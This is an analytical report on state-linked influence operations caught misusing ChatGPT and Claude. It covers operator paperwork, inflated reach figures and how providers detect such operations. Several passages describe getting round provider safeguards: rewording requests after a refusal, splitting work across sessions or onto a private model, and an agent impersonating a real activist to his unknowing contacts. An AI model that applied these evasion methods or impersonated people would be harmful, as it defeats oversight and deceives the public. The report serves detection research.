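One user also had the agent take over a copy of a real activist's Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now that person. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people at once. The operators also collected profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by details such as city, occupation and arrest history. These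 profiles could endanger those people if the Iranian authorities obtained them.

According to Anthropic, at least four of the people involved worked for the National Council's official media. A committee approved material, and users often wrote "per our contract" and referred to the MEK's leadership. Anthropic considers central direction likely but cannot verify its extent. The formal approval committee makes it less plausible that staff were running a project of their own.

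The network's public material fits the attribution, since it replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". But any MEK supporter could have done the same. Anthropic cites no outside investigation that identifies the users, so the attribution, as in the Emirati case, depends on Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic says it found both operations through internal investigations. It does not say whether the repeated files set off its detection systems or whether investigators read them after something else drew their attention. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company published technical indicators for security teams but no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Other investigators can therefore look for the accounts and websites but cannot read the memory files,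 and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many operations use such files.

### Neutral wording and divided work

Honest organisations write standing instructions too. A newspaper may give its agent a list of banned words and approved sources, and a charity with several social media accounts needs rules about which one posts what. The harbour file is suspicious because of its secret sponsor and its attempt to make the accounts look unconnected. Its author could rewrite those parts:

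- Mission: inform residents about the costs of the harbour.
- Do not mention individual companies.
- Use everyday words.
- Leave ten minutes between posts.

The agent would probably write much the same posts from this version, because the posts depend more on the rules than on the reasons for them. Similarly, Claude could have written a dossier without being told which Emirati officials would read it, and the user could have added their names afterwards. After Claude objected to a request from the Malaysian platform's operator, the operator also found milder wording and carried on.

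Neutral rules work less well when something unexpected happens. If a resident asks one of the harbour accounts who pays for its posts, an agent with the first file has instructions on what to hide, but one with the second has none and might reply that it is an AI working for somebody it can't name. The operator could prevent this by adding "If anyone asks, say you are a parent from the town", but that line would again reveal the deception. The longer an agent deals with real people unattended, the more lines like this its operator is likely to need.

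An operator could also divide the work between systems. Infobae's *Anthropic desarticula una campaña con IA para influir en la opinión pública* (2026) describes a weapons case from the same Anthropic report, in which users in northern Yemen hid what their software was for and split the work over many sessions so that no single one showed their purpose. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all, and Anthropic eventually suspended the accounts. Others may have avoided detection by splitting their work, and Anthropic would not have been able to report them.

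An influence operation could keep its doctrine in an open-weight model on its own machines and send Claude only separate writing jobs. Claude's provider would then see requests for content without any stated mission. The drawback is that the other model would have to do the planning and check the results, which are the jobs for which an operator is most likely to want a strong model. The Deadshot user had a private platform and might have been able to split the work this way, but sent Claude the doctrine.

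Anthropic reports that operators are becoming more careful about security, for example by removing codenames and metadata from documents before delivering them. This hides the codenames from recipients, but if Claude helped write the documents, the codenames may already have passed through Anthropic's servers.

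## Reports and sales pitches that exaggerate: VAGue Focus, Fish Food, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

A sales pitch may be less accurate than a standing instruction file, because it only has to win a contract and no agent has to follow it. Some operators have had chatbots write their pitches. In June 2025 OpenAI described VAGue Focus, an operation probably run from China, whose members posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts to collect intelligence. According to KIOS, they used ChatGPT to write posts and X account biographies and to translate messages from Chinese into English. They also produced what looked like marketing material, offering fake social media campaigns and "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources". Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access.

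OpenAI found that these claims fitted the group's online activity. This confirms that the group approached people under false identities, but not that anyone became a source, which is what a customer would be paying for.

A sales pitch can also exaggerate who uses the product. In February 2025 OpenAI reported on users in China who were debugging a social media monitoring tool and writing sales descriptions of it. The users claimed that it sent the Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. The claim may be true, but a vendor looking for its first government contract would also have good reason to make it.

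The proposals in Fish Food, a case OpenAI published in February 2026, were for work nobody had yet done. The case involved Rybar, a Russian pro-war media network best known for its Telegram channel. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with government backing, reports that users wrote prompts in Russian and generated posts in several languages, including English and Spanish. They also made videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and had ChatGPT write comments to accompany an article accusing Germany of building a network of influence in Moldova. One of the most popular ChatGPT-written posts on Rybar's X account received 150,000 views.

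The users also had ChatGPT draft proposals for interference in Africa, including a budget. The budget shows what they thought the work would cost, or what they hoped to be paid for it, but not that anyone approved the money. The 150,000 views don't support the African proposals either, because they belong to a post on an account that already had an audience, while the African work would have needed local contacts and local media. Without a later status report like the one on the Takaichi campaign, a proposal is evidence only of intent.

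### What Dark Clark's operators told their superiors

Two operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 show that reports on finished work can be very inaccurate. Such reports ought to be more reliable than proposals, because the work should have left traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers both operations and has a separate section on internal reporting for each.

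OpenAI named the first one Dark Clark, after an invented woman called Mia Clark. Its operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and apparently worked from Russia. Their targets were in Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. Most of the work they requested was reports to their superiors, but they also asked for fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings.

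The reports were most informative about the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre publicly said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its researchers were real people who interviewed experts and wrote most of its material themselves. OpenAI thinks they acted in good faith and didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

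An operator who wanted to impress Moscow could have found the centre's website and claimed to run the centre. OpenAI considered whether the users only worked for the centre or observed it, and concluded that they probably controlled it. According to *OpenAI: Russia and Iran Use ChatGPT to Spread False Information* (24 Chasa, 2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article that relays NBC News, this conclusion rests on reports that discussed salaries and hiring and firing decisions. Those details are hard to get from a website. A superior who pays the salaries can also check them against the accounts, so a false figure is riskier than a false boast about public opinion. A dishonest manager might still put nonexistent people on the payroll.

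We can't judge how useful the centre was from who controlled it. Articles about the Indian diaspora would do little to damage Ukraine's reputation, and original research by honest staff may have contained no propaganda. Perhaps the operators were building the centre's credibility for later use. But 60 articles would also look good in a progress report, regardless of their effect.

### The school event in Peru

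The best-documented success in the reports began with an email address. The operators' account and the outside evidence fit together like this:

1. The operators said they created an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority in Lima and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine. This step rests on their own account.
2. The emails told schools to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire and many Poles detest, because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event, according to KJZZ.
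3. The operators said they then placed stories in Peruvian and Polish media, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism. OpenAI found the stories.
4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish report by suggesting a ban on the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. This happened in public.

The last two steps are well established, but whether the operators caused them depends on the first two. Someone could have read about the school in Extra and invented the emails afterwards. That seems unlikely, because a Peruvian school had no obvious reason to choose Bandera as a subject without a prompt from outside. OpenAI treats the story as a "Russian fake".

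This chain is also the main published support for OpenAI's rating of Five on the Breakout Scale. The Five seems right if the operators were behind the event. A Six would not be justified, because one member's suggestion is not a policy. An investigator who knew only about the articles and the politician would have had no reason to link them to Russia. OpenAI made the link through a report by people who had an interest in claiming the result.

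The rating does not measure persuasion either. The Polish politician may already have wanted such a ban and used the Peruvian story because it supported the argument.

### Taking credit for other people's events

According to CNA, Dark Clark's operators also asked ChatGPT to find other people's incidents that they could claim as their own successes.

This request makes it less useful to compare a report with public activity, as OpenAI did with Sneer Review's performance review. Suppose 400 people protest outside a ministry over unpaid wages. An operator asks a chatbot to list last month's protests, picks this one and writes, "Our campaign brought 400 people onto the streets." A search will confirm the date, the ministry and the 400 people, because the operator copied those details from the public record.

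A claim about Ecuador shows the difference between confirming an event and confirming who caused it. *From Fake Letters to Audio Fakes* (Glavcom, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, reports that the operators claimed to have used another false email address to persuade schools in Ecuador to hold a loyalty ceremony. The pupils were to swear allegiance to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the founder of the American security company Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news reports that matched the story, and a denial from the education ministry. The operators could have taken their story from the news.

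In Bolivia, a fake recording circulated in May during protests against the government. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the authorities were about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this. The operators had a better claim to authorship here if they wrote the script with ChatGPT, because the words would then have been in their account before anyone heard them. OpenAI says that some of the material they produced this way did circulate online, but it could not corroborate some of the claims in their reports about fake recordings in Bolivia.

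The order of events is therefore more important than the match. A script, draft email or hashtag that appears in a chat before it appears in public points to the operator, while a description that appears in a chat after newspapers reported the story could have come from any reader. A provider can usually tell which came first because it has the time of each request.

The operator's superior receives a finished report in which the protest is a success, but OpenAI saw the operator asking which events could be used in it. Few other sources on influence operations show an exaggeration while its author is still preparing it. Someone who obtained only the finished report would have had to identify the exaggeration from other evidence.

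The official denials also need careful interpretation. In March a TikTok video spread the false claim that Ecuador's government was using front companies to recruit men to fight for Ukraine, and the operators also circulated a recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. According to 24 Chasa, several fact-checks and official denials across the region appear to respond to Dark Clark's propaganda. A denial shows that officials thought a rumour had spread far enough to be worth answering, but not how many people believed it, though an operator could easily present it as evidence of that.

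OpenAI did not name the organisation behind the campaign. The users asked ChatGPT about Politology, the former Wagner branch linked to the radio station in Bangui, much more often than about any other Russian organisation. That would make sense if they worked there, worked for a rival, or hoped to be hired.

### Bogus Bylines and its deceptive calculation

OpenAI called the second operation Bogus Bylines. Its operators wrote mostly in Persian, apparently from Iran, and posed as seven invented journalists from the United States and other Western countries. They used ChatGPT to help polish and pitch articles, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) says that articles appeared more often after the war began in 2026. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer,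 but Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran.

OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client, but it could not identify either. The nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. NBC News counted at least 21 by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British site. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a community section where anyone can register and staff do not review posts before publication. A contractor could report both to a client as "published in Western media", although only the Middle East Monitor articles needed an editor's approval.

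The same operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, with much less success. The comments OpenAI found usually had single- or double-digit likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the two parts separately, giving the articles a Four and the comments a Two. A single rating would have hidden the comments' failure behind the articles' success, and a contractor might want to hide such a failure in the same way when reporting to a client.

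In their internal reports, the operators used what OpenAI called a "deceptive calculation" of their impact on social media, possibly to look more effective. According to UA.News' *OpenAI blocks accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence operations*, which relays an article in The Hill, both operations exaggerated their results by questionable or plainly deceptive methods.

A contractor can inflate reach without inventing any numbers. In this fictional example, three news sites publish four articles by an invented journalist in one month, and each site shares all four on its Facebook page.

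| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the three pages | 2,000,000 + 300,000 + 50,000 | 2,350,000 |
| "Reach" in the report to the client | 2,350,000 × 4 articles | 9,400,000 |
| Times Facebook shows the posts, if each appears to 3 percent of followers | 9,400,000 × 0.03 | 282,000 |
| Times someone opens an article, if 1 percent of those showings lead to a click | 282,000 × 0.01 | 2,820 |

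The client reads that the campaign reached 9.4 million people, more than 3,300 times the number of clicks. The follower counts are accurate, and the client can look them up. But the calculation assumes that every follower sees every post, counts each follower once per article, and counts people who follow two of the pages twice. It also credits the contractor with an audience that the news sites spent years building.

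Reports can exaggerate the reach of comments in a similar way. If an operator comments on a politician's post that 500,000 people have seen, the report can list 500,000 views for the comment, although most of those people never scrolled down to it.

One of the real outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, according to Antoniuk. OpenAI fairly uses that figure to describe the audience the operators might have reached. It is misleading only if someone presents it as the number of readers.

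### Why the reports exaggerate

The people who write these reports depend on their readers for wages, promotion or the next contract. The sponsor of a covert campaign has fewer ways to check doubtful figures than a reader in most office jobs, who could ask a colleague, call a customer or hire an auditor. The accounts have false names, an outside auditor would be another person who could expose the campaign, and it is hard to measure whether a few hundred comments changed a voter's mind.

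An official who commissioned the campaign may not want to check the report very hard, because they have to justify the spending to someone more senior, and a large number helps officials at every level do that.

Exaggeration of this kind is older than chatbots. In September 2024 several European news organisations reported on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the Doppelganger campaign, which copied the websites of newspapers such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel. One of the outlets, VSquare, found that the company claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how much the company posted, not whether anyone read it.

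Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency had misled its funders about its effect. It had collected Western articles and reports that exposed Doppelganger and used them as evidence of success. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), by James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia of Lund University, also examined the files and found that public exposure had helped the agency show its funders that it mattered.

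Dark Clark's operators could quote OpenAI's rating of Five in their next report without exaggerating. Keeping such findings secret would prevent this, but then the Peruvian schools and the centre's researchers would not know who had been writing to them. A rating helps the operators less if the provider publishes their failures alongside it, as OpenAI did with the comments in Bogus Bylines.

The leaked files were still valuable evidence. When the US Justice Department seized 32 domains connected with Doppelganger in September 2024, it relied partly on the agency's internal planning documents to explain the campaign's aims. Anyone could confirm that the domains existed by visiting them. An agency can lie about how many minds it has changed and still record accurately which websites it has copied, because its staff need that information.

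### Which claims deserve more trust

Procedures are usually the most reliable part of an operator's paperwork. If a report tells staff to log in to each account daily or to send a pitch from a certain address, a false instruction would get in the way of their work. A description written only for a superior is a little less reliable, since staff may have skipped steps they claim to have taken.

Claims about tasks and output are also fairly credible when the reader can count the results, as OpenAI did with the Philippine company's TikTok channels. Bogus Bylines could send its client a link to each article. A false number would be easy to discover, although the author can still choose what to count.

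A provider can see what its own model did but not what another company's model did. An operator may claim to have tested another company's latest model simply because it sounds modern. OpenAI, for example, could not confirm which models the Chinese "cyber special operations" teams had tested.

Claims about reach deserve much less trust, even when every figure in the calculation is correct. An investigator should ask whether the operator counted followers, impressions, clicks or people. Claims about effects on opinion are weaker still, because the operator seldom has any way to know them.

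Claims of credit are the hardest to judge because the event is often real and only the operator's connection to it is false. Checking them requires material the operator had before the public did, such as an early draft or an email sent from the false address. If a Peruvian school kept the message from "Lima", it could confirm the first step of that story, which newspapers could not.

Reports of results are generally suspect, but admissions of failure, such as the Chinese user's figures on posts that hardly anyone shared, are an exception. Even so, a contractor might report poor results to ask for a larger budget or to blame a predecessor. A report's credibility can depend as much on who would read it and what the writer wanted from them as on whether the news is good or bad.

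## Operations found by other means: the Burke Institute, a French network and a Kenyan campaign

A provider can expose an operation even if no user pastes a staff report into its chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic published three such cases in August and September 2026. The companies relied mainly on social media posts, websites, publication times and a tip, although users in two of the cases also made revealing requests.

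### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives an address in Israel. Its website publishes a "sovereignty index" that supposedly measures how independent each country is. According to OpenAI, the index favours Russia. Oddly, it also gives Vatican City a higher average than Spain, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*.

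In August OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and very likely came from Russia. The users wrote in Russian and mostly asked for English social media posts recommending the institute's articles. They also asked for replies to strangers on the newsletter site Substack, typically inviting them to follow the institute. A press officer at any small institute could have made these requests. The users also told ChatGPT to hide any sign in its wording that they were Russian. Even that could be innocent, since many Israelis speak Russian and may not want it to show in their English.

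OpenAI learned more from the website than from the requests. It found AI-generated posts on five platforms and followed them to the site. The articles there did not come from its models, so investigators compared them with published research. In a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts, they found 34 copies. One was a Migration Policy Institute paper on migration governance, whose authors include Kate Hooper. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and showed her photograph. OpenAI thinks the false names were meant to hide where the articles came from, but in this case someone may have mistaken Howell for Hooper.

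Another article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic light coalition because of its parties' colours, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German author would be unlikely to use the word, so it was probably left over from a machine translation. This suggests a Slavic-speaking author, though not necessarily a Russian one.

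The list of experts was easy to check. It included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, as well as scholars who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*) that she had no association with the institute. Brandt found at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, on the list, and none of them had heard of the institute.

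OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which then found 24 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), they had about 200 followers on each platform, although the operators spent around $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzales. The operators also uploaded fabricated papers by invented authors to real academic websites. Meta separately found links between the operation and people in Russia, which supports OpenAI's attribution.

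OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. Most posts had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI mentioned "some indications" that the material reached authentic audiences but did not say what those indications were.

The institute denied that it was illegitimate. In a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it argued that other people's use of its name or publications was not "in itself" evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". That is true of strangers who share its links, but OpenAI says the institute's own Substack account posted replies that the banned users had generated, and strangers could not have put copied articles on the institute's website. Brandt points out that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial of the site's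 claim that they were partners.

OpenAI could not determine who was behind the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI does not know how they were connected to the users in Russia.

This case did include operational requests. One user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. TechRadar calls these "performance summaries", which suggests they resembled the staff paperwork in the Sneer Review case. OpenAI does not describe them that way, and the user may only have wanted to know what the channels had posted.

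Requesting both a logo for an American channel and Russian summaries of its content still suggests an influence operation. Someone studying propaganda might want the summaries but would not design the logo, and a genuine American editor would not need the summaries. OpenAI does not say whether these requests led it to the channels or it already knew about them.

### About 70 news sites and one deployment

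The French case, GTG-54002, is a better comparison because Anthropic describes no reports, plans or invoices. The operation used one Claude account to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites that posed as local newsrooms and targeted readers on six continents. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists. About 70 matching X accounts promoted the articles, and more than 250 others commented on them.

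Every request asked for JSON, web page formatting, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site. A program could then publish the articles automatically, and the links were meant to improve the sites' position in search results.

The format could be innocent, but the rewriting was harder to explain. The account had Claude give real news stories a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Debate practice might account for the opposing versions, but not for publishing them as the work of two independent newsrooms.

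The operators registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran every site from a single deployment, or installation, of the same software. This let Anthropic connect the sites to one operator account. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that other investigators can look for sites it missed.

The timing of their articles also linked the sites. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, changing the tone for different regions.

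Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, but does not explain how it linked the account to the company. It could not confirm who commissioned the articles but suspected customers with an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, partly because 318 articles dealt with Congo and typically supported its government. Those articles make up less than 4 percent of the total, so they are weak evidence of who paid for the rest. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) describes the agency as serving clients with strong interests in the conflict, which is more definite than Anthropic's wording.

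Anthropic rated the network a Two because it found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It says it stopped the operation early, before the network had built a real audience. But its September 2026 report covers only operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed between the simultaneous articles and the ban.

The sites were public throughout that time, and anyone could have compared them. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker at Soma Média Lab in Kinshasa, told Global Voices that his team had not recognised the full extent of the operation. Congolese journalists have trouble getting reliable electricity and affordable internet access, and another journalist said that most of the tools they need cost money. These constraints can keep journalists from finding evidence even when it is public.

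### Fifty posts at a time

In GTG-54004, a user had Claude turn topics, talking points and hashtags into batches of exactly 50 posts about Kenyan politics. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. In several sessions, Claude added a button for copying all the posts at once.

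The user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people rather than a coordinated campaign. Like the phrase "water army" in Tech and Tariffs, this instruction disclosed more than a request for content needed to.

Anthropic found the account after OpenAI told it about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which suggests that OpenAI had already banned the user or the campaign once. Neither the tip nor Anthropic's description of it shows how OpenAI recognised the activity, so an operational request to ChatGPT may have contributed to that earlier detection.

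The same user also worked for retail brands under the name "Elkins Marketer" and used the same template word for word. In one job, Claude turned a promotional message into posts that seemed to come from ordinary people, with a link in every fifth post. These two fictional requests show how little has to change:

- "Turn these notes about our yoghurt offer into 50 posts. They should sound like shoppers who happened to notice it."
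- "Turn these notes about the electricity tariff into 50 posts. They should sound like citizens who happened to notice it."

The yoghurt posts are deceptive too if the shoppers don't exist. A dairy advertising the offer under its own name could still want 50 posts with a link in every fifth, but it would not need to invent shoppers. The evidence of deception is therefore the instruction about who should seem to be speaking. The batch size and the links identify the template, and only the subject determines whether the posts are political.

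Anthropic rated the campaign a One. It found no evidence of government involvement but thought the posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. Its report says that it removed "the organization behind" the campaign, but also that it has not identified the organisation responsible. The second statement is safer to rely on. If the user was a marketer who sold posts to anyone, the political slant would be better evidence of the client's politics than of the user's.

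### What the other signals need

Five kinds of evidence did most of the work in these cases. Each has its own requirements, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What investigators need | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated format | Many requests to compare, which normally only the provider has | Unrelated users have the same software or template |
| Shared infrastructure | Registration and hosting records, some of them public | Unrelated sites use the same hosting company |
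| Matching text | The public text and either the model's output or an earlier publication | Someone copied a post they liked |
| Timing | Exact times for many posts or articles | Newspapers publish the same agency report within minutes |
| Tip | Someone who has already found part of the operation | The informant is mistaken |

Investigators could still examine formats, infrastructure, text and timing if operators never described their work to a chatbot. The French agency's publishing program depended on a fixed format whether or not anyone explained what the sites were for. The Burke Institute's copied papers were on a public website, and the originals could be found without access to anyone's chats.

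Operators can still make these links harder to find. Meta describes an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan that used different staff and devices for each of its media brands. Meta connected the brands anyway, and keeping them separate must have taken the operators extra time and equipment. The French agency could likewise have set up 70 separate deployments, but it would have had to maintain each one.

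Timing is easier to disguise, since a program can wait a random number of minutes before it publishes, but some operators don't do even that. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* describes 11 websites that the analytics company Graphika identified in August 2025. They published AI-generated summaries and translations of material from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. Their posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute, and Graphika could compare the two without seeing any prompts. A French government agency later identified 13 such sites.

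Repeated matches in publishing schedules are also stronger evidence than one set of simultaneous articles, because a newspaper group may publish the same story on all its local sites at once. In the French case, the articles of 11 September mattered because the sites claimed to be independent of one another.

Platforms can also see when accounts take actions other than publishing. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network revived dormant Facebook pages and renamed them at the same time, according to Meta. Another network, from Ukraine and Bulgaria, posted identical text from different accounts in very quick succession, which Meta took as a sign that a script was running the accounts.

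Tips are different because they depend on how the informant found the operation. All Eyes on Wagner had invoices when it alerted Anthropic to the network in the Central African Republic, so its tip did not require the operators to tell Claude anything. The Kenyan tip is less clear because nobody has published what OpenAI saw first.

Social media companies provide the best evidence that investigators can identify influence operations without operators' own descriptions of them. Meta has reported on such operations since 2017, years before ChatGPT was released. It says it identified the networks in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, and that these are hard to hide completely even with AI. However, Meta has an interest in presenting its methods as effective, and its Burke Institute investigation also needed information from OpenAI.

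These signals are less useful for finding out who ordered the work. Shared hosting can show that one party runs 70 sites, but a client who pays for an article does not appear in the hosting records. A staff report or an instruction file may name the client or the intended reader, as the "Deadshot" file did, although many operators leave this information out.

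## How reliable the signal is

How useful operational requests are as a signal depends on how often they lead a provider to an operation and how often to an honest user. The evidence below comes from sixteen published cases, including all nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Case | Request | Published lead | Corroboration | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (2024) | Debug code for posting on Telegram | Not stated | Matching comments on Telegram | Whether this code posted them |
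| Influence-for-hire service (2025) | Decide whether a persona should reply | Not stated | Another provider's link to an actor it had already banned | The clients |
| Sneer Review (2025) | Write a performance review | Bulk requests for posts | The network's public behaviour | A user's claim to work for the Propaganda Department |
| "Cyber special operations" (2026) | Edit status reports | Not stated | A rare hashtag on several platforms | Staff numbers, fake immigration officials |
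| Data Center Bandwagon (2026) | Edit work reports | Not stated in the provider's report | Related posts in a university archive | Who commissioned the posts |
| Dark Clark (2026) | Write reports for superiors | Not stated | News stories about a school event in Peru | The emails to the schools |
| Bogus Bylines (2026) | Write internal reports on reach | Not stated | Nearly 100 published articles | The firm and its client |
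| Radio station in Bangui (2026) | Draft contracts, score staff | Outside tip | Leaked documents and invoices | Whether anyone signed the contracts |
| Iranian institutions (2026) | Write ministry plans and persona systems | "Internal investigations" | Public sources on the officials' roles | The users' names, which are unpublished |
| "Deadshot" (2026) | Follow a standing instruction file | "Internal investigations" | Near-identical graphics on X | Whether anyone delivered the UN testimony |
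| Iranian opposition network (2026) | Follow shared memory files | "Internal investigations" | Posts in the group's own media | How far leaders directed the work |
| Malaysian platform (2026) | Build dashboards for fake accounts | "Internal detections" | A fake news site and video channel | Whether the million views arrived |
| Bangladeshi pipeline (2026) | Fill fixed batches of fake news | "Internal investigations" | Matching videos on several channels | Any role for the party |
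| French news network (2026) | Write formatted articles | "Ongoing investigations" in the region | Shared hosting, simultaneous articles | The customers |
| Kenyan posts (2026) | Write 50 "spontaneous" posts at a time | Tip from another provider | Clusters of accounts praising the minister | The organisation responsible |
| Russian state media (2026) | Write articles and broadcast copy | "Internal detections" | Exact matches with published text | Share of the outlets' output |

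Thirteen of these cases involved an operational request. The French, Kenyan and Russian state media cases involved content requests, as far as Anthropic has described them. No provider has said that an operational request was the lead in any of the thirteen. One started with bulk requests for posts, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), and another with the tip about Bangui. The other eleven could have started either way, so an operational request was the lead in between zero and eleven cases.

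Anthropic's wording gives only a slight indication of how it found the account. "Internal detections" suggests that software flagged the account, and "internal investigations" suggests that people were already looking for something.

The record on corroboration is better, since in every case evidence outside the conversation fitted what the user had written. In the state media case, Anthropic confirmed that copy by an employee of a Russian broadcaster had aired at least once. Such matches show that a campaign took place and that the user was involved in it or knew about it. Half of the gaps in the last column concern who ordered, directed or paid for the work, and those arrangements leave fewer public traces.

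### What each kind of request proves

A request is evidence of an influence operation only if operators make it more often than other people do. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. If, for example, 30 percent of operators and 3 percent of other users asked for help with a login script, the ratio would be 10, and the request would multiply the odds that the user is an operator by 10. If 30 percent of both groups asked, the ratio would be 1 and the request would not be evidence either way, even if every operation needed the script.

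Common tasks are therefore the weakest evidence. Translation, debugging and monthly summaries have likelihood ratios close to 1 because so many people need them. Some administrative requests look suspicious only in hindsight. OpenAI banned a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements and allocate desks and dormitory places. A boarding school could make the same requests. Some of the centre's staff also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams, which a school would be less likely to do.

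A request for help controlling many accounts is stronger evidence, at least if the accounts belong to supposedly separate people, because few users have reason to manage a hundred invented individuals. But such a request does not prove that those individuals will ever post anything. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform and to write for more than 255 invented social media users. It suspected that the account holder was stockpiling fake accounts for later use. But its list of indicators describes the names as part of a synthetic training corpus (invented examples for developing software), not as accounts used in an operation.

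Intent to conceal is stronger evidence still, but how strong depends on what the user wants to hide. Scammers have told ChatGPT to remove long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, but many honest people ask for the same thing so that a cover letter doesn't look machine-written. Hiding a sponsor is less common, although ghostwriters and public relations firms do it legally. Making fifty accounts controlled by one person look unconnected on a real platform is the hardest to explain innocently, although a few researchers have had an innocent reason.

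A named employer or client is the strongest evidence when it appears together with concealment. A name alone is very common, since press officers tell chatbots where they work every day. A document that names the client and explains how to hide the client's role is rare outside influence operations, and it points to who the operation is for, which remains unknown in half of the cases. This evidence also needs the most checking, because a user can easily type a false name.

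### A worked example

Even a request that other users rarely make can be a misleading sign of an influence operation when operators are much rarer than other users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Every other input in this example is an assumption.

| Step | Operators | Other users | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users (number of operators assumed) | 2,000 | About 1.2 billion | |
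| A filter flags 40% of operators and 1 in 100,000 others (both assumed) | 800 | About 12,000 | About 6% |
| A second, independent check keeps half of the flagged operators and 1 in 100 of the flagged others (both assumed) | 400 | About 120 | About 77% |

The filter flags 15 honest users for every operator it catches. An operator is 40,000 times as likely as an honest user to trigger it, but there are 600,000 honest users for every operator.

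The second check has a likelihood ratio of only 50, but it turns a list of mostly false positives into one of mostly real operators. However, the two checks together find only 400 of the 2,000 operators. The other 1,600 continue operating, and a provider that published the 400 would have no direct way of knowing about them.

The result also depends on how many operators there are, which nobody has measured. If there were 200 instead of 2,000, fewer than 1 percent of the filter's flags would be correct, and only a quarter would be correct after the second check.

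### When two checks repeat one mistake

The increase from 6 to 77 percent depends on the checks being independent. An honest user wrongly flagged by the filter must be no more likely than other honest users to be wrongly flagged by the second check.

Suppose the filter looks for lists of personas, and the second check uses a language model to look for signs of coordination in the same conversations. A game developer writing dialogue for twelve villagers will probably be flagged by both, for the same reason. If the second check keeps half of the wrongly flagged users instead of 1 in 100, 6,000 of them remain alongside 400 operators. About 6 percent of the flags are then right, the same as before the second check, and the provider has lost half the operators. If the check keeps 1 in 10 of the wrongly flagged users, about 1,200 of them remain and a quarter of the flags are right.

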